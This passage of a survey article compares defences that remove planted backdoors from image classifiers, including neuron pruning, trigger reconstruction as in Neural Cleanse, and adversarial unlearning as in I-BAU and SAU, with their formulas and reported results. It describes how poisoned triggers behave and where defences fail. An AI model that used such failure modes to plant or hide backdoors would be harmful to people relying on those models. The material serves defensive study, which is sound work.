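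The inner step finds the ξ and ζ that raise the error most. The outer step then adjusts m to keep the error low both with and without the disturbance, and the two steps alternate. If ε is 0.4, the disturbance can raise the weights of a neuron with a mask value of 1 to 1.4 times their normal size, but those of a neuron with a mask value of 0.2 to only 0.6 times. Lowering a neuron's mask value therefore helps protect the network from it, while the first term discourages doing this to neurons that the normal task needs. Finally, the defender prunes the neurons with the lowest mask values.

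In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ANP cut the average ASR across eight attacks from 95% to 23%, while the network's normal accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.8%. ANP's effect varied widely between attacks, reducing the ASR to below 2% for two of them but leaving it at 85% for one called Trojan.

AWM disturbs the images instead of the weights. According to Dunnett and colleagues, its developers had found that ANP stopped working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images. That limit is not firm, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests ANP still reduced a patch attack to 1.5% with 50 images. AWM solves:

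min over m of { λ₁·L(x; m ⊙ θ) + λ₂ · max over δ of L(x + δ; m ⊙ θ) + λ₃·‖m‖₁ }

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and δ is a single change of limited size that AWM adds to every clean image. Because the same δ has to work on every image, it resembles a trigger. The last term is the sum of the mask values and pushes them towards zero. AWM leaves the mask values as fractions, so it can weaken a filter without removing it. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the last term grows with the number of filters, which makes it hard to find settings that work equally well on large and small networks.

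*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a trigger more directly. It assumes that the defender has already computed a good approximation of the trigger, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't apply when the defender can't produce one. The defender adds the approximate trigger to clean images, keeps their true labels, and calculates how strongly the resulting error depends on each filter's weights. The defender then prunes one filter at a time, starting with the one that has the largest average gradient, until clean accuracy falls too far or the error on the triggered images stops improving. The researchers tested the method with 2, 10 or 100 images per class, because even 1% of a large training set may be more than a defender can get.

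### Unlearning the normal task first

In Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), from 2023, the defender first trains the network to increase its error on the clean set, until the network has lost most of its normal ability. The RNP paper argues that the backdoor survives, and that the damaged network therefore tends to assign clean images to the target class. The defender then freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask that restores as much accuracy on the clean set as possible. Filters that push images towards the target class hinder this recovery, so their mask values should fall to zero. Finally, the defender applies the mask to the original network.

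Dunnett and colleagues accept that published feature maps fit this account, but say its developers have not tested it in a wide enough range of settings. Pruning can also remove far too much. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, RNP reduced the input-specific attack's success rate from 99% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 57% to 16%.

Lin and colleagues looked more closely at what unlearning does to individual neurons. For each one, they added up how far its weights had moved:

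NWCₖ = Σᵢ |θᵢ(after) − θᵢ(before)|

where i runs over the weights of neuron k and NWC stands for neuron weight change. They made a backdoored network unlearn clean images, and separately made the same network unlearn triggered ones. The neurons that changed most in one case also tended to change most in the other. A defender can only do the first, but it gives a good idea of what the second would reveal.

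As in RNP, the backdoor survives when the network unlearns its normal task, even though the neurons behind it change a great deal. Lin and colleagues explain this by proposing that the normal task and the backdoor share neurons. Unlearning clean images makes these neurons respond even more strongly to the trigger, which overwhelms their normal function.

Their method, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), ranks neurons by weight change and selects the top 15%. It pools the weights of these neurons and zeroes the 70% that changed most, keeping the rest because the neurons also help with the normal task. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on large gradients, because they also observed that neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients during unlearning than those in clean networks.

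Lin and colleagues tested TSBD on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the training data. The defense used a clean set 5% the size of the training data. The average ASR fell from 97.3% to 2.2%, and average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.3% to 91.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, TSBD lowered accuracy a little. Against Blended, for example, the ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.3% and accuracy from 56.0% to 53.6%.

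Min and colleagues' method, ULRL, applies the same idea to the network's final layer, which has one neuron per class. The defender makes the network unlearn the clean set until its accuracy there drops below 20%, then flags any final-layer neuron whose weights changed abnormally. The defender judges abnormality by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect, so ULRL should be less prone to the problem of the seven channels above. The defender then restores the original weights, replaces those of the flagged neurons with random ones, and retrains the whole network. During retraining, a penalty pushes the flagged neurons' new weights to point away from their original ones.

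In Min and colleagues' worked example, a Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the method flagged neurons 0 and 6, and class 0 was the target. After eight passes through the clean set, the ASR had fallen from 99.9% to 0.5% and accuracy from 93.5% to 90.4%. But each final-layer neuron computes the score for one class, so the classifier can't do without it. Flagging neuron 0 amounts to identifying the target class, and ULRL then relies on retraining to remove the backdoor, which is some way from the original idea of cutting it out.

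With 1% of the training data as its clean set, ULRL cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.2% to 1.2% across twelve attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the ASR to zero for all nine attacks tested. Results were weaker on VGG19, a different network design, where the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.7% after cleaning and one attack still worked 37% of the time.

Min and colleagues also report that ULRL raised average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4.6 points, but the gain comes entirely from one model. The Blind attack had left that model with 2% clean accuracy, which no buyer would have accepted, and retraining raised it by 54.5 points. The other eight models lost 1.7 points on average.

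### Adding parts instead of cutting them

Two methods add parts to the network and leave all its original weights unchanged. Dunnett and colleagues loosely class both as pruning, because the added parts suppress what the backdoor channels do.

Wang and colleagues cap each channel's activity, on the premise that a backdoor makes some neurons abnormally active. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while real birds or road signs vary, so the network learns to respond to the trigger very strongly. Suppose a channel's values lie between 0 and 3 on clean images and reach 20 on triggered ones. A cap of 3 doesn't affect clean images and removes most of the trigger's effect. Because the channel still functions normally on clean images, this method can work even when the backdoor shares channels with normal features.

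To set the ceilings, the defender looks for the lowest values that keep the network accurate:

minimise Σₗ ‖zₗ‖₂, subject to accuracy on the clean set of at least 95%

where zₗ lists the ceilings for layer l. In practice, the method minimises the squared difference between the class scores with and without the ceilings, and adds a penalty on high ceilings, which it adjusts automatically to meet the accuracy requirement.

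Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of trigger, each with one source class and with several. For four of the triggers, the attack success rate fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12% with 20 clean images per class, and to between 1% and 2.4% with 500. With 500 images per class, clean accuracy fell by one or two points from about 91%. The fifth trigger, a chessboard pattern added to the whole image, still worked more than 99% of the time with 20 images per class and more than half the time with 500. Wang and colleagues found that images with this pattern produce only slightly more activity inside the network than clean images do, so a ceiling on activity removes little.

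Dunnett and colleagues complain that Wang and colleagues don't report recovery accuracy for this method. The omission matters because clipping the trigger's signal may not let enough of the original object's signal through for the network to recognise it.

Zhu and colleagues insert an extra layer, the neural polarizer, near the end of the network and train it to filter out the trigger's effect. It is named after optical polarizers, which let through light of one orientation and block the rest. The layer is a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. The convolution replaces the channel values at each position in the image with weighted mixtures of them, so it can remove a particular combination of channels without switching off any one of them, which ordinary pruning can't do.

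Training the layer requires a guess at both the trigger and the target class. For each clean image x with true class y, the method takes the highest-scoring wrong class, y′, as the target. It then computes a small change δ that pushes the image towards y′, and trains the layer to minimise:

λ₁·L(x, y) − λ₂·log(1 − s_y′(x + δ)) − λ₃·[log s_y(x + δ) + log(1 − s_k(x + δ))]

Here s is the network's probability for a class, and k is the most probable wrong class for the changed image. The first term preserves normal accuracy, the second discourages predictions of the guessed target, and the third encourages the network to classify the changed image confidently as its true class. Because δ stands in for the trigger, the method combines pruning with trigger approximation.

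Zhu and colleagues tested the polarizer against eight attacks, using 5% of the training data as clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 95.2% to 1.6% and accuracy from 93.0% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 89.9% to 2.2%, but accuracy dropped from 56.5% to 50.5%. With only 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 0.2% for a patch attack and about 9% and 11% for two attacks with less visible triggers. Dunnett and colleagues point out that nobody checked how often the guessed target class was correct. Guessing seems to hurt performance, since variants given the target class usually did better.

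### How separate the units really are

If a network's channels fall into two groups, pruning can remove all the backdoor channels and none of the others, as in the second phase of pruning that Liu and colleagues describe. If the channels form a continuum, no cutoff cleanly separates the backdoor channels from the rest, and removing more channels makes the network safer but less accurate.

Dunnett and colleagues think that channels are closer to a continuum than to two distinct groups, backdoor and clean. They point to the CLP researchers' own plots, where most channels had a trigger-activated change (TAC) above zero and the channels did not form two clusters. Wang and colleagues found that attacks still worked between 32% and 90% of the time after Fine-Pruning, and suggested that there may be no neurons reserved solely for the backdoor.

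A TAC above zero is weak evidence that a channel carries the backdoor, because even a harmless sticker would change the output of most channels a little. But small changes matter if they add up. A hundred channels that each add 0.1 to the target class's score have the same effect as one channel that adds 10. If the effect is spread over a hundred channels, a defender who removed only the few most sensitive ones would leave most of it in place. An attacker who controls training can deliberately spread the backdoor over many weights.

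Lin and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly. They zeroed neurons in order of weight change until the ASR first fell to 0.05% or less, then repeated the process while zeroing only the most-changed weights among those neurons. They then fine-tuned the second version, with and without their gradient penalty. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, on CIFAR-10. The LF attack uses a smooth trigger with no fine detail, and SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image.

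| Attack | Before cleaning | Whole neurons zeroed | Selected weights zeroed | Then ordinary fine-tuning | Then fine-tuning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 69.5 / 0.0 | 80.9 / 0.0 | 90.7 / 1.7 | 90.7 / 1.4 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 76.1 / 0.0 | 82.7 / 0.0 | 91.4 / 6.4 | 91.6 / 2.6 |
| LF | 93.2 / 99.3 | 76.4 / 0.0 | 82.4 / 0.0 | 91.5 / 5.6 | 91.2 / 2.6 |
| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 74.6 / 0.0 | 83.1 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 7.6 | 91.6 / 1.7 |

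Removing whole neurons to get rid of the backdoor lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points. Some of that loss may come from a poor ranking of the neurons, since a defender who knew the trigger might have removed fewer. But Lin and colleagues found that their ranking matched TAC better than the rankings from Fine-Pruning, CLP, ANP and RNP, so the trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal is probably even worse with those older methods.

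The fine-tuning columns suggest that the cut did not remove the whole backdoor. A classifier with 92% accuracy and no backdoor can be expected to misclassify roughly 1% of images from other classes as the target class. An ASR of 1.4% is close to that rate, but 7.6% is well above it. Fine-tuning used only clean images, so the remaining weights must have retained some trace of the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues and Min and colleagues concede that the two tasks overlap, but argue that cleaning can work without fully separate units if the defender cuts more finely and repairs the damage afterwards. The table supports this. Zeroing selected weights instead of whole neurons roughly halved the loss of accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered most of the rest. The polarizer goes further by working on combinations of channels. Zhu and colleagues found that it did better in deeper layers, where they say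 features become easier to separate.

This reply gives up much of the original hypothesis and relies on fine-tuning for much of the backdoor's removal. But the cut still matters. In Lin and colleagues' main tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning without a cut left an average ASR of 35%, compared with 2% for TSBD. A badly chosen cut can leave a higher ASR than no cut, as in the case of Fine-Pruning, which also cuts and then fine-tunes but left 55%.

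## Approximating the trigger and training it away

Another family of methods looks for the backdoor at the input, whereas pruning methods look inside the network. The defender computes a stand-in for the trigger and trains the classifier to assign the true labels to images that contain it. If the stand-in and the real trigger depend on the same internal rule, this training should also stop the real trigger from working.

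A good stand-in for the trigger also makes the model misclassify nearly every image that carries it. The training algorithm can use these errors to determine which weights to change. Clean images alone provide little of this information.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier as dividing the space of images into regions, one per class. Moving every image into a different class's region normally takes a large change. In a backdoored classifier, adding the trigger moves images into the target class's region, so the change required is no larger than the trigger. The method therefore measures how large a change each class requires and looks for a class that requires a much smaller change than the others.

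For each candidate class t, it solves:

min over m, p of { L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ·‖m‖₁ }

where x runs over the clean images. The part inside f is the patch formula, except that the mask m and pattern p are now unknown. L is the classifier's error if t counts as the right answer, so lowering it sends more images to t. The sum of the mask values, ‖m‖₁, measures how much of the image the change covers. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which lets the defender search by gradient descent. The method adjusts λ as it goes so that the change still sends more than 99% of the images to t.

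The search gives one mask size per class. For example, the sizes for a ten-class model might be 95, 102, 98, 110, 100, 105, 97, 103, 99 and 22. Their median is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 3.0. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which is comparable to a standard deviation. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 4.45.

The last class scores 77.5 / 4.45 = 17.4, far above the cut-off of 2, so the defender takes it to be the target class. The class with a mask of 110 also exceeds the cut-off, at 2.4, but the defender flags only classes with unusually small masks, because a large mask just means that the class is hard to reach.

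Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. A digit recogniser, a traffic-sign classifier and two face recognisers had a white square as the trigger. The other two were face recognisers backdoored with an earlier attack called Trojan, which computes a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their six clean counterparts were below 2. The test also flagged some classes that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 of the 1,283 in one face recogniser.

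Once the defender has a stand-in, Neural Cleanse offers two repairs. One is pruning, in which the defender compares each neuron's activity on clean images with and without the stand-in, then removes the neurons with the largest differences until the stand-in no longer works. Fine-Pruning lacks such a stopping signal. On traffic signs, removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought attack success close to zero and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. In the recogniser with 1,283 faces, that layer had only 160 neurons, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked much better. On all four white-square models, it brought attack success below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

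For unlearning, Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the original training data, added the stand-in to a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained the classifier for one pass. They repeated this with the real trigger instead of the stand-in, and again with only clean images. The table gives the ASR of the real trigger, in per cent.

| Model | Before repair | Unlearning the stand-in | Unlearning the real trigger | Clean images only |
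|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Faces (65 people) | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Trojan Square | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. The first four rows are strong evidence for the method, because the same amount of training without the stand-in hardly affected the backdoor. The two Trojan rows are much weaker evidence, since clean images alone did almost as well. The defender in this setting has no training data to sample, but Wang and colleagues report that their defence works about as well with held-out test images.

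### Where the search breaks down

If the trigger is large, the target class's mask can be as big as the other classes' masks, so the outlier test misses it. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes. It depends on how much an image must change to be misclassified as one of the other classes, which tends to be more when there are many classes.

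The test also fails if the attacker targets many classes. For example, seven of the ten classes might be targets, with masks of 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24 and 25, while the other three have masks of 98, 100 and 103. The median is then 23.5 and the scaled deviation 2.97, so the smallest mask scores only 1.2. The three untargeted classes score above 25, but the test flags only unusually small masks, and theirs are unusually large.

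The search itself can still succeed in such a case. When Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for every one of the 43 traffic-sign classes, unlearning a stand-in for each class reduced average attack success to 2.8%. They also planted nine triggers at different places in the image, all with the same target class. One round of search and repair disabled only one of the nine, but three rounds reduced the attack success rate of every trigger to below 5%.

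A backdoor that works on only one source class takes longer to find, because the defender has to search every ordered pair of classes. Even the basic search can be slow. At 14.6 seconds per class, it took 5.2 hours for a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, and a full search of the larger Trojan models could have taken 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by finishing only the promising searches and a random sample for comparison, and stopping the rest early.

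More computing time doesn't help if the formula can't express the trigger. A single mask and pattern can't shift every pixel of an image along a curve, as WaNet does, or change from one image to the next. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels and so miss triggers such as a change of style. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for the trigger in the network's internal features.

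Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how often trigger inversion methods identify the right target class in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they trained ten models, each with a different target class, and ran every method five times on each model. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Neural Cleanse was right every time for patches and for Blended, whose faint overlay covers the whole image, but only 16% of the time for WaNet and 18% for the input-specific attack. FeatureRE did only slightly better on the last two, at 18% and 22%.

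Neural Cleanse may be less dependable than these perfect scores suggest. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, ran it on patches, blends and warps across several datasets and network designs, and it ranked the true target first in only 35% of cases. They attribute the low rate to warping, but warps were only one of the three kinds of trigger, so Neural Cleanse must have missed many patches or blends too. Its results seem to depend heavily on the model, the settings or the implementation.

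Another weakness is that Neural Cleanse keeps only one pattern per class, though many patterns may activate the same backdoor. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, tried to recover the whole range. The defender has no real triggers to learn from, but can score any proposed pattern by how well it activates the backdoor. Their algorithm, MESA, splits the patterns into levels by score and trains a separate generator for each level. Each generator learns to produce patterns that are as varied as possible, and MESA draws from the generators at random. BAERASER, from 2022, uses MESA to recover triggers. It then trains the model to increase its error in predicting the target class from those triggers, with a penalty that protects normal accuracy.

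### Setting the normal features aside first

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier methods are wrong to start with backdoor features, because a defender has no examples of them and has to guess what they look like. The defender does have plenty of examples of normal features. Xu and colleagues' method, BTI-DBF, therefore first finds the features that normal classification uses and then looks for the trigger in the remaining features.

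The method splits the network into its convolutional layers, S, which turn an image into features, and the final layers, T, which turn features into class scores. It learns a mask m with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature:

min over m of Σ { L(T(S(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(T(S(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) }

The first term favours a mask that keeps enough features to classify clean images correctly. The second favours leaving out only features that aren't enough to classify those images correctly. Features with mask values near 1 count as normal, and those near 0 might contain a backdoor.

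BTI-DBF then trains a generator G, a network that takes an image and returns an altered version:

min over G of Σ { ‖(S(x) − S(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(S(x) − S(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ }, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

The generator G learns to preserve the normal features and change the remaining ones as much as possible, while altering the image by no more than τ. The formula has no target class, so one search replaces the usual search for each class. Because G can change each image differently, it can also imitate warps and input-specific triggers. Xu and colleagues report that the search took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the time the fastest alternative took.

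To clean the model, the defender trains it to classify both x and G(x) correctly, with a penalty that keeps their features close. The defender then trains a new generator against the repaired model and repeats the process.

BTI-DBF identified the target class every time for five of the six attacks and 98% of the time for the other. When Xu and colleagues skipped the separation of features, its success rate at this task fell to between 22% and 68%. With a clean set 5% the size of the training data, the full defence cut the attack success rate to between 0.9% and 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points. It also kept every attack's success rate below 10% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

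Repeating the search also helped. Without it, a patch trigger still worked 22% of the time and a Blended one 32%, compared with 1% and 8% under the full defence. A single generator apparently covers only part of the weakness, which is consistent with the reasoning behind MESA.

Like pruning, the approach assumes that the backdoor and the normal task use different features. If they use the same ones, no mask can separate them, and Xu and colleagues concede that their method relies to some extent on such a separation. The mask also can't prove that a backdoor exists, because a network trained without one may have features that it doesn't need for the clean set, and the generator will excite those as well.

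### Searching for the worst disturbance

An adversarial example is an image with a small change computed to make a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training protects a classifier by repeatedly finding such changes and training on the altered images with their true labels. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for removing backdoors, called I-BAU.

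The defender wants the classifier to give an image x its true label y even after the attacker has added a trigger δ. The defender doesn't know δ, but can assume that its size is at most C and prepare for the worst case. The target class is also unknown, so I-BAU measures harm by the error on the true label. Finally, the attacker needs one trigger that works on every image, so the same δ has to apply to the whole clean set. Together, these conditions give a min-max problem:

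min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ) }, where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's weights and n is the number of clean images. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate δ for each image. AWM, the pruning method that adds one δ to all images, uses the same inner step to learn a mask. Zeng and colleagues treat Neural Cleanse and similar methods as a special case in which the defender solves the inner problem and then the outer one, without accounting for how each affects the other.

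The defender can try to solve the whole problem by alternating between finding the worst δ and adjusting θ to reduce the error it causes. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times with an existing algorithm for finding disturbances that work on many images, and attack success fell slowly and erratically. One cause was that the algorithm adds up changes computed for single images, which can cancel out. The other was how alternating training computes the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights.

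Changing θ affects the error directly, and also indirectly, because the disturbance that the inner step finds will shift in response. Write δ(θ) for that disturbance. The full gradient is:

∇H(δ(θ), θ) = ∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

At the exact worst case, the indirect term is zero because a small allowed shift in δ no longer changes the error. Ordinary adversarial training therefore keeps only the direct term. In practice, however, the inner step stops after a few rounds, before δ reaches the worst case, so the indirect term isn't zero and leaving it out updates θ in the wrong direction.

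A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let H = 2θδ − δ². The worst disturbance is δ = θ, which gives an error of θ², so at θ = 4 the worst-case error has a slope of 8. Suppose that the inner step stops at δ = 2 instead of 4. The direct term is then 2δ = 4, only half of the correct slope. I-BAU estimates how δ responds to θ from the curvature of H:

∂δ/∂θ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

In the example, this is −(−2)⁻¹ × 2 = 1. Since ∂H/∂δ is 2θ − 2δ = 4, the indirect term adds 4, and the total is 8, as it should be.

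The correction is exact here because H is quadratic. For a neural network, the formula for ∂δ/∂θ strictly holds only where ∂H/∂δ is zero, and there the correction isn't needed. Zeng and colleagues use the formula at other points as an approximation, arguing that methods based on curvature usually work even with inaccurate estimates. An iterative solver limits the computation required. In their tests, the resulting method was far steadier than simple alternation, and a single outer step was often enough to stop a patch attack.

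They also proved upper limits on how often a new image with a trigger could fool the cleaned model. These limits shrink as the clean set grows. An earlier limit for linear classifiers, which allowed a separate disturbance for each image, included a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The new limit for linear classifiers doesn't have this factor, so robustness to one shared disturbance should carry over to new images more easily than robustness to separate ones.

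On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data with each of seven triggers and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. I-BAU cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 3% and 18%, and accuracy fell from about 85% to between 82% and 84%. On traffic signs, attack success fell to about 5% or less and accuracy generally rose.

I-BAU's advantage was clearest where Neural Cleanse's outlier test failed. In one attack, the trigger made the CIFAR-10 model assign each image to the class after its true one. Neural Cleanse left attack success at 83%, while I-BAU cut it to 10%, though accuracy fell six points. With seven triggers for seven different classes, Neural Cleanse found no trigger. I-BAU cut average attack success from 98% to 13%, but accuracy fell from 86% to 77%.

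With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the success rate of one of the Trojan attacks from 100% to 4%, but accuracy also fell from 85% to 77%. I-BAU took about seven seconds to bring the success rate of an attack on CIFAR-10 below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes.

For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues report attack success after I-BAU at the point where the model's accuracy had dropped about as much as it did under the most effective rival defence. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but a defender cleaning a real model has no such reference and can't tell when to stop.

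Later tests of I-BAU gave conflicting results. Xu and colleagues found that it kept the success rate of all six of their attacks below 10% on CIFAR-10 but failed on their ImageNet subset. In *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the input-specific attack still worked 63% of the time on CIFAR-10 after I-BAU. They had expected trouble with such triggers, because I-BAU assumes that one δ works on every image.

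### Keeping only the shared disturbances

Wei and colleagues let every image have its own disturbance, as in ordinary adversarial training. This covers input-specific triggers, but it also includes many disturbances unrelated to the backdoor, and training against all of them lowers accuracy. Their method, SAU, uses the original backdoored model to decide which disturbances to keep.

During cleaning, the defender has two models: the original, which stays fixed, and the current one, which is changing. A disturbance that fools the current model falls into one of three groups:

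- It makes both models give the same wrong answer.
- It fools the current model, while the original gives the right answer.
- It makes the two models give different wrong answers.

Only the first group, where both models give the same wrong answer, can contain a working trigger. Suppose the trigger makes the original model classify a stop sign as "speed limit". The attack still works on the current model only if that model also outputs "speed limit". If it outputs "warning", it has made a mistake, but the backdoor hasn't worked.

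Wei and colleagues turn this argument into a pair of inequalities:

backdoor risk ≤ shared adversarial risk ≤ ordinary adversarial risk

Backdoor risk is the current model's ASR. Ordinary adversarial risk is the share of images outside the target class that some allowed disturbance can make the model misclassify. The middle quantity counts only shared disturbances for images on which the trigger worked in the original model, and it counts ordinary disturbances for the rest. Backdoor risk can't exceed this quantity, so reducing it limits backdoor risk, with less wasted effort than ordinary adversarial training. The inequalities hold only if the real trigger is among the allowed disturbances.

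In practice, the defender doesn't know the target class or which images the trigger works on, so SAU looks for shared disturbances on the whole clean set. Its inner step looks for a disturbance that raises both models' error and keeps their predicted probabilities similar. Write k for the original model's answer to the disturbed image. If k is wrong, the outer step adjusts the current model to reduce:

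λ₁·L(x, y) − λ₂·log(1 − s_k(x + δ))

where s_k is the current model's probability for class k. The first term preserves accuracy on the clean image, and the second pushes the current model away from the original's wrong answer.

The two models start out identical, so any disturbance that fools one fools the other in the same way. The distinction begins to matter as the current model changes, because SAU continues to target weaknesses of the original model but not new ones that training may have introduced.

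Wei and colleagues tested SAU with clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 1.5% for a patch, 6.1% for Blended, 1.3% for the input-specific attack and 4.2% for LF, the attack with a smooth trigger. Accuracy dropped two to three points in three of these cases and rose one point in the input-specific case. SAU also remained effective when the attacker had poisoned half of the training data.

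SAU was less successful at restoring correct classifications. After SAU, the CIFAR-10 model classified 91% of clean images correctly but only 65% of images with the Blended trigger, and it assigned another 29% of the triggered images to wrong classes other than the target. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 50% on clean images and 25% on triggered ones. The outer step probably contributes to this, because its second term discourages the original model's answer without specifying the correct one. For example, a stop sign that the model now classifies as "warning" satisfies that term.

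SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed against it on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. Their search let each pixel change by at most 0.2, while the largest change from WaNet's warping averaged 0.17 per image on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the real trigger was therefore outside the range of the search, and the inequalities no longer applied.

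### Repairing the model through a small adapter

Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and SAU all adjust the whole network. Arazzi and Nocera propose a much smaller repair using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models by training few parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds an update ΔW = BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a 512 by 512 matrix, a rank-8 update has 8 × (512 + 512) = 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 for a full update.

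Their method uses adapters both to find the target class and to repair the model. For each class, the defender trains an adapter towards that class and measures the size of the update ΔW and how closely it aligns with W. If the model has already learned a shortcut to the class, the update should be small and well aligned. The defender runs this test once with clean images and once with images synthesised from the model. If both runs identify the same class, the defender repairs only that class; otherwise, the defender considers a few candidates. This method ranked the true target first in 87% of cases when the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data, but it was much less reliable at 1%.

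The method builds the stand-in by solving Neural Cleanse's mask-and-pattern problem for the suspected class from several random starting points and keeping the smallest mask. If the mask is compact, the defender trains the adapter on clean images with and without the stand-in, using true labels for both. If the mask is large and spread out, the search has probably failed to isolate the trigger, so the method instead uses a short round of plain fine-tuning with clean images. It used this fallback in about 29% of the settings tested.

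Arazzi and Nocera compared the small-adapter repair with other methods on models whose target class they had identified correctly. After the repair, attack success averaged 19.9%, with a median of 9.7%, and clean accuracy averaged 78.2%. I-BAU lowered average attack success further, to 8.3%, but reduced clean accuracy to 54.6%.

On CIFAR-100, patch triggers still worked 46% of the time on average after the repair, compared with 18% for warps, although in theory a compact stand-in should work best for patches. The repair also varied widely for patches, working well on some models and hardly at all on others.

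The method can also leave a model unchanged, which matters because most suspect models probably have no backdoor. It did so for 36 of 48 clean models. Repairing the other 12 lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points on average and by at most 4.7. When Arazzi and Nocera applied I-BAU and another full-model method to clean CIFAR-10 models, the average drop in accuracy was between 20 and 31 points.

### Is the stand-in the backdoor?

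All these methods risk finding an ordinary adversarial example and training the model to resist it, while leaving the backdoor in place. Wang and colleagues write that a trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial change is specific to one image and usually fails on others. They also point out that an attacker has to plant a backdoor but can find adversarial changes for an untampered model.

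In practice, the line between adversarial disturbances and backdoor triggers is less clear. Some adversarial disturbances fool a model on many images, and some triggers differ from image to image. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes natural backdoors, which arise in models trained without any attack. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the model can learn to identify anyone wearing them as that person. TrojAI's evaluators likewise found patches that fooled traffic-sign classifiers with no planted backdoor. A defender who finds a small change that fools the model on most images still doesn't know whether an attacker planted a backdoor.

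For cleaning, where the stand-in came from matters less than whether removing its effect also removes the real trigger's effect. Neural Cleanse shows that it may not. In the white-square models, the stand-in was in the same place as the real trigger and about the same size or smaller. In the Trojan models, it was elsewhere and less than a sixth of the real trigger's size. The neurons most involved in the Trojan Square backdoor had an average activity of 2 on clean images, 8 with the stand-in and 17 with the real trigger. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of that model's neurons, the stand-in's success rate fell to 10%, but the real trigger still worked 87% of the time.

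Neural Cleanse identifies the correct target class for a warped trigger only 16% of the time, so most of the triggers it reconstructs must exploit some other weakness in the classifier. Unlearning them may still help by disturbing the weights, but that benefit would come from retraining rather than from approximating the trigger well.

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test of ordinary adversarial examples. On Tiny ImageNet, they replaced SAU's way of choosing disturbances, its way of training against them, or both with the ordinary versions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

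| Disturbances | Training step | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU's | 50.6 / 0.3 | 51.5 / 0.0 | 51.3 / 0.7 |
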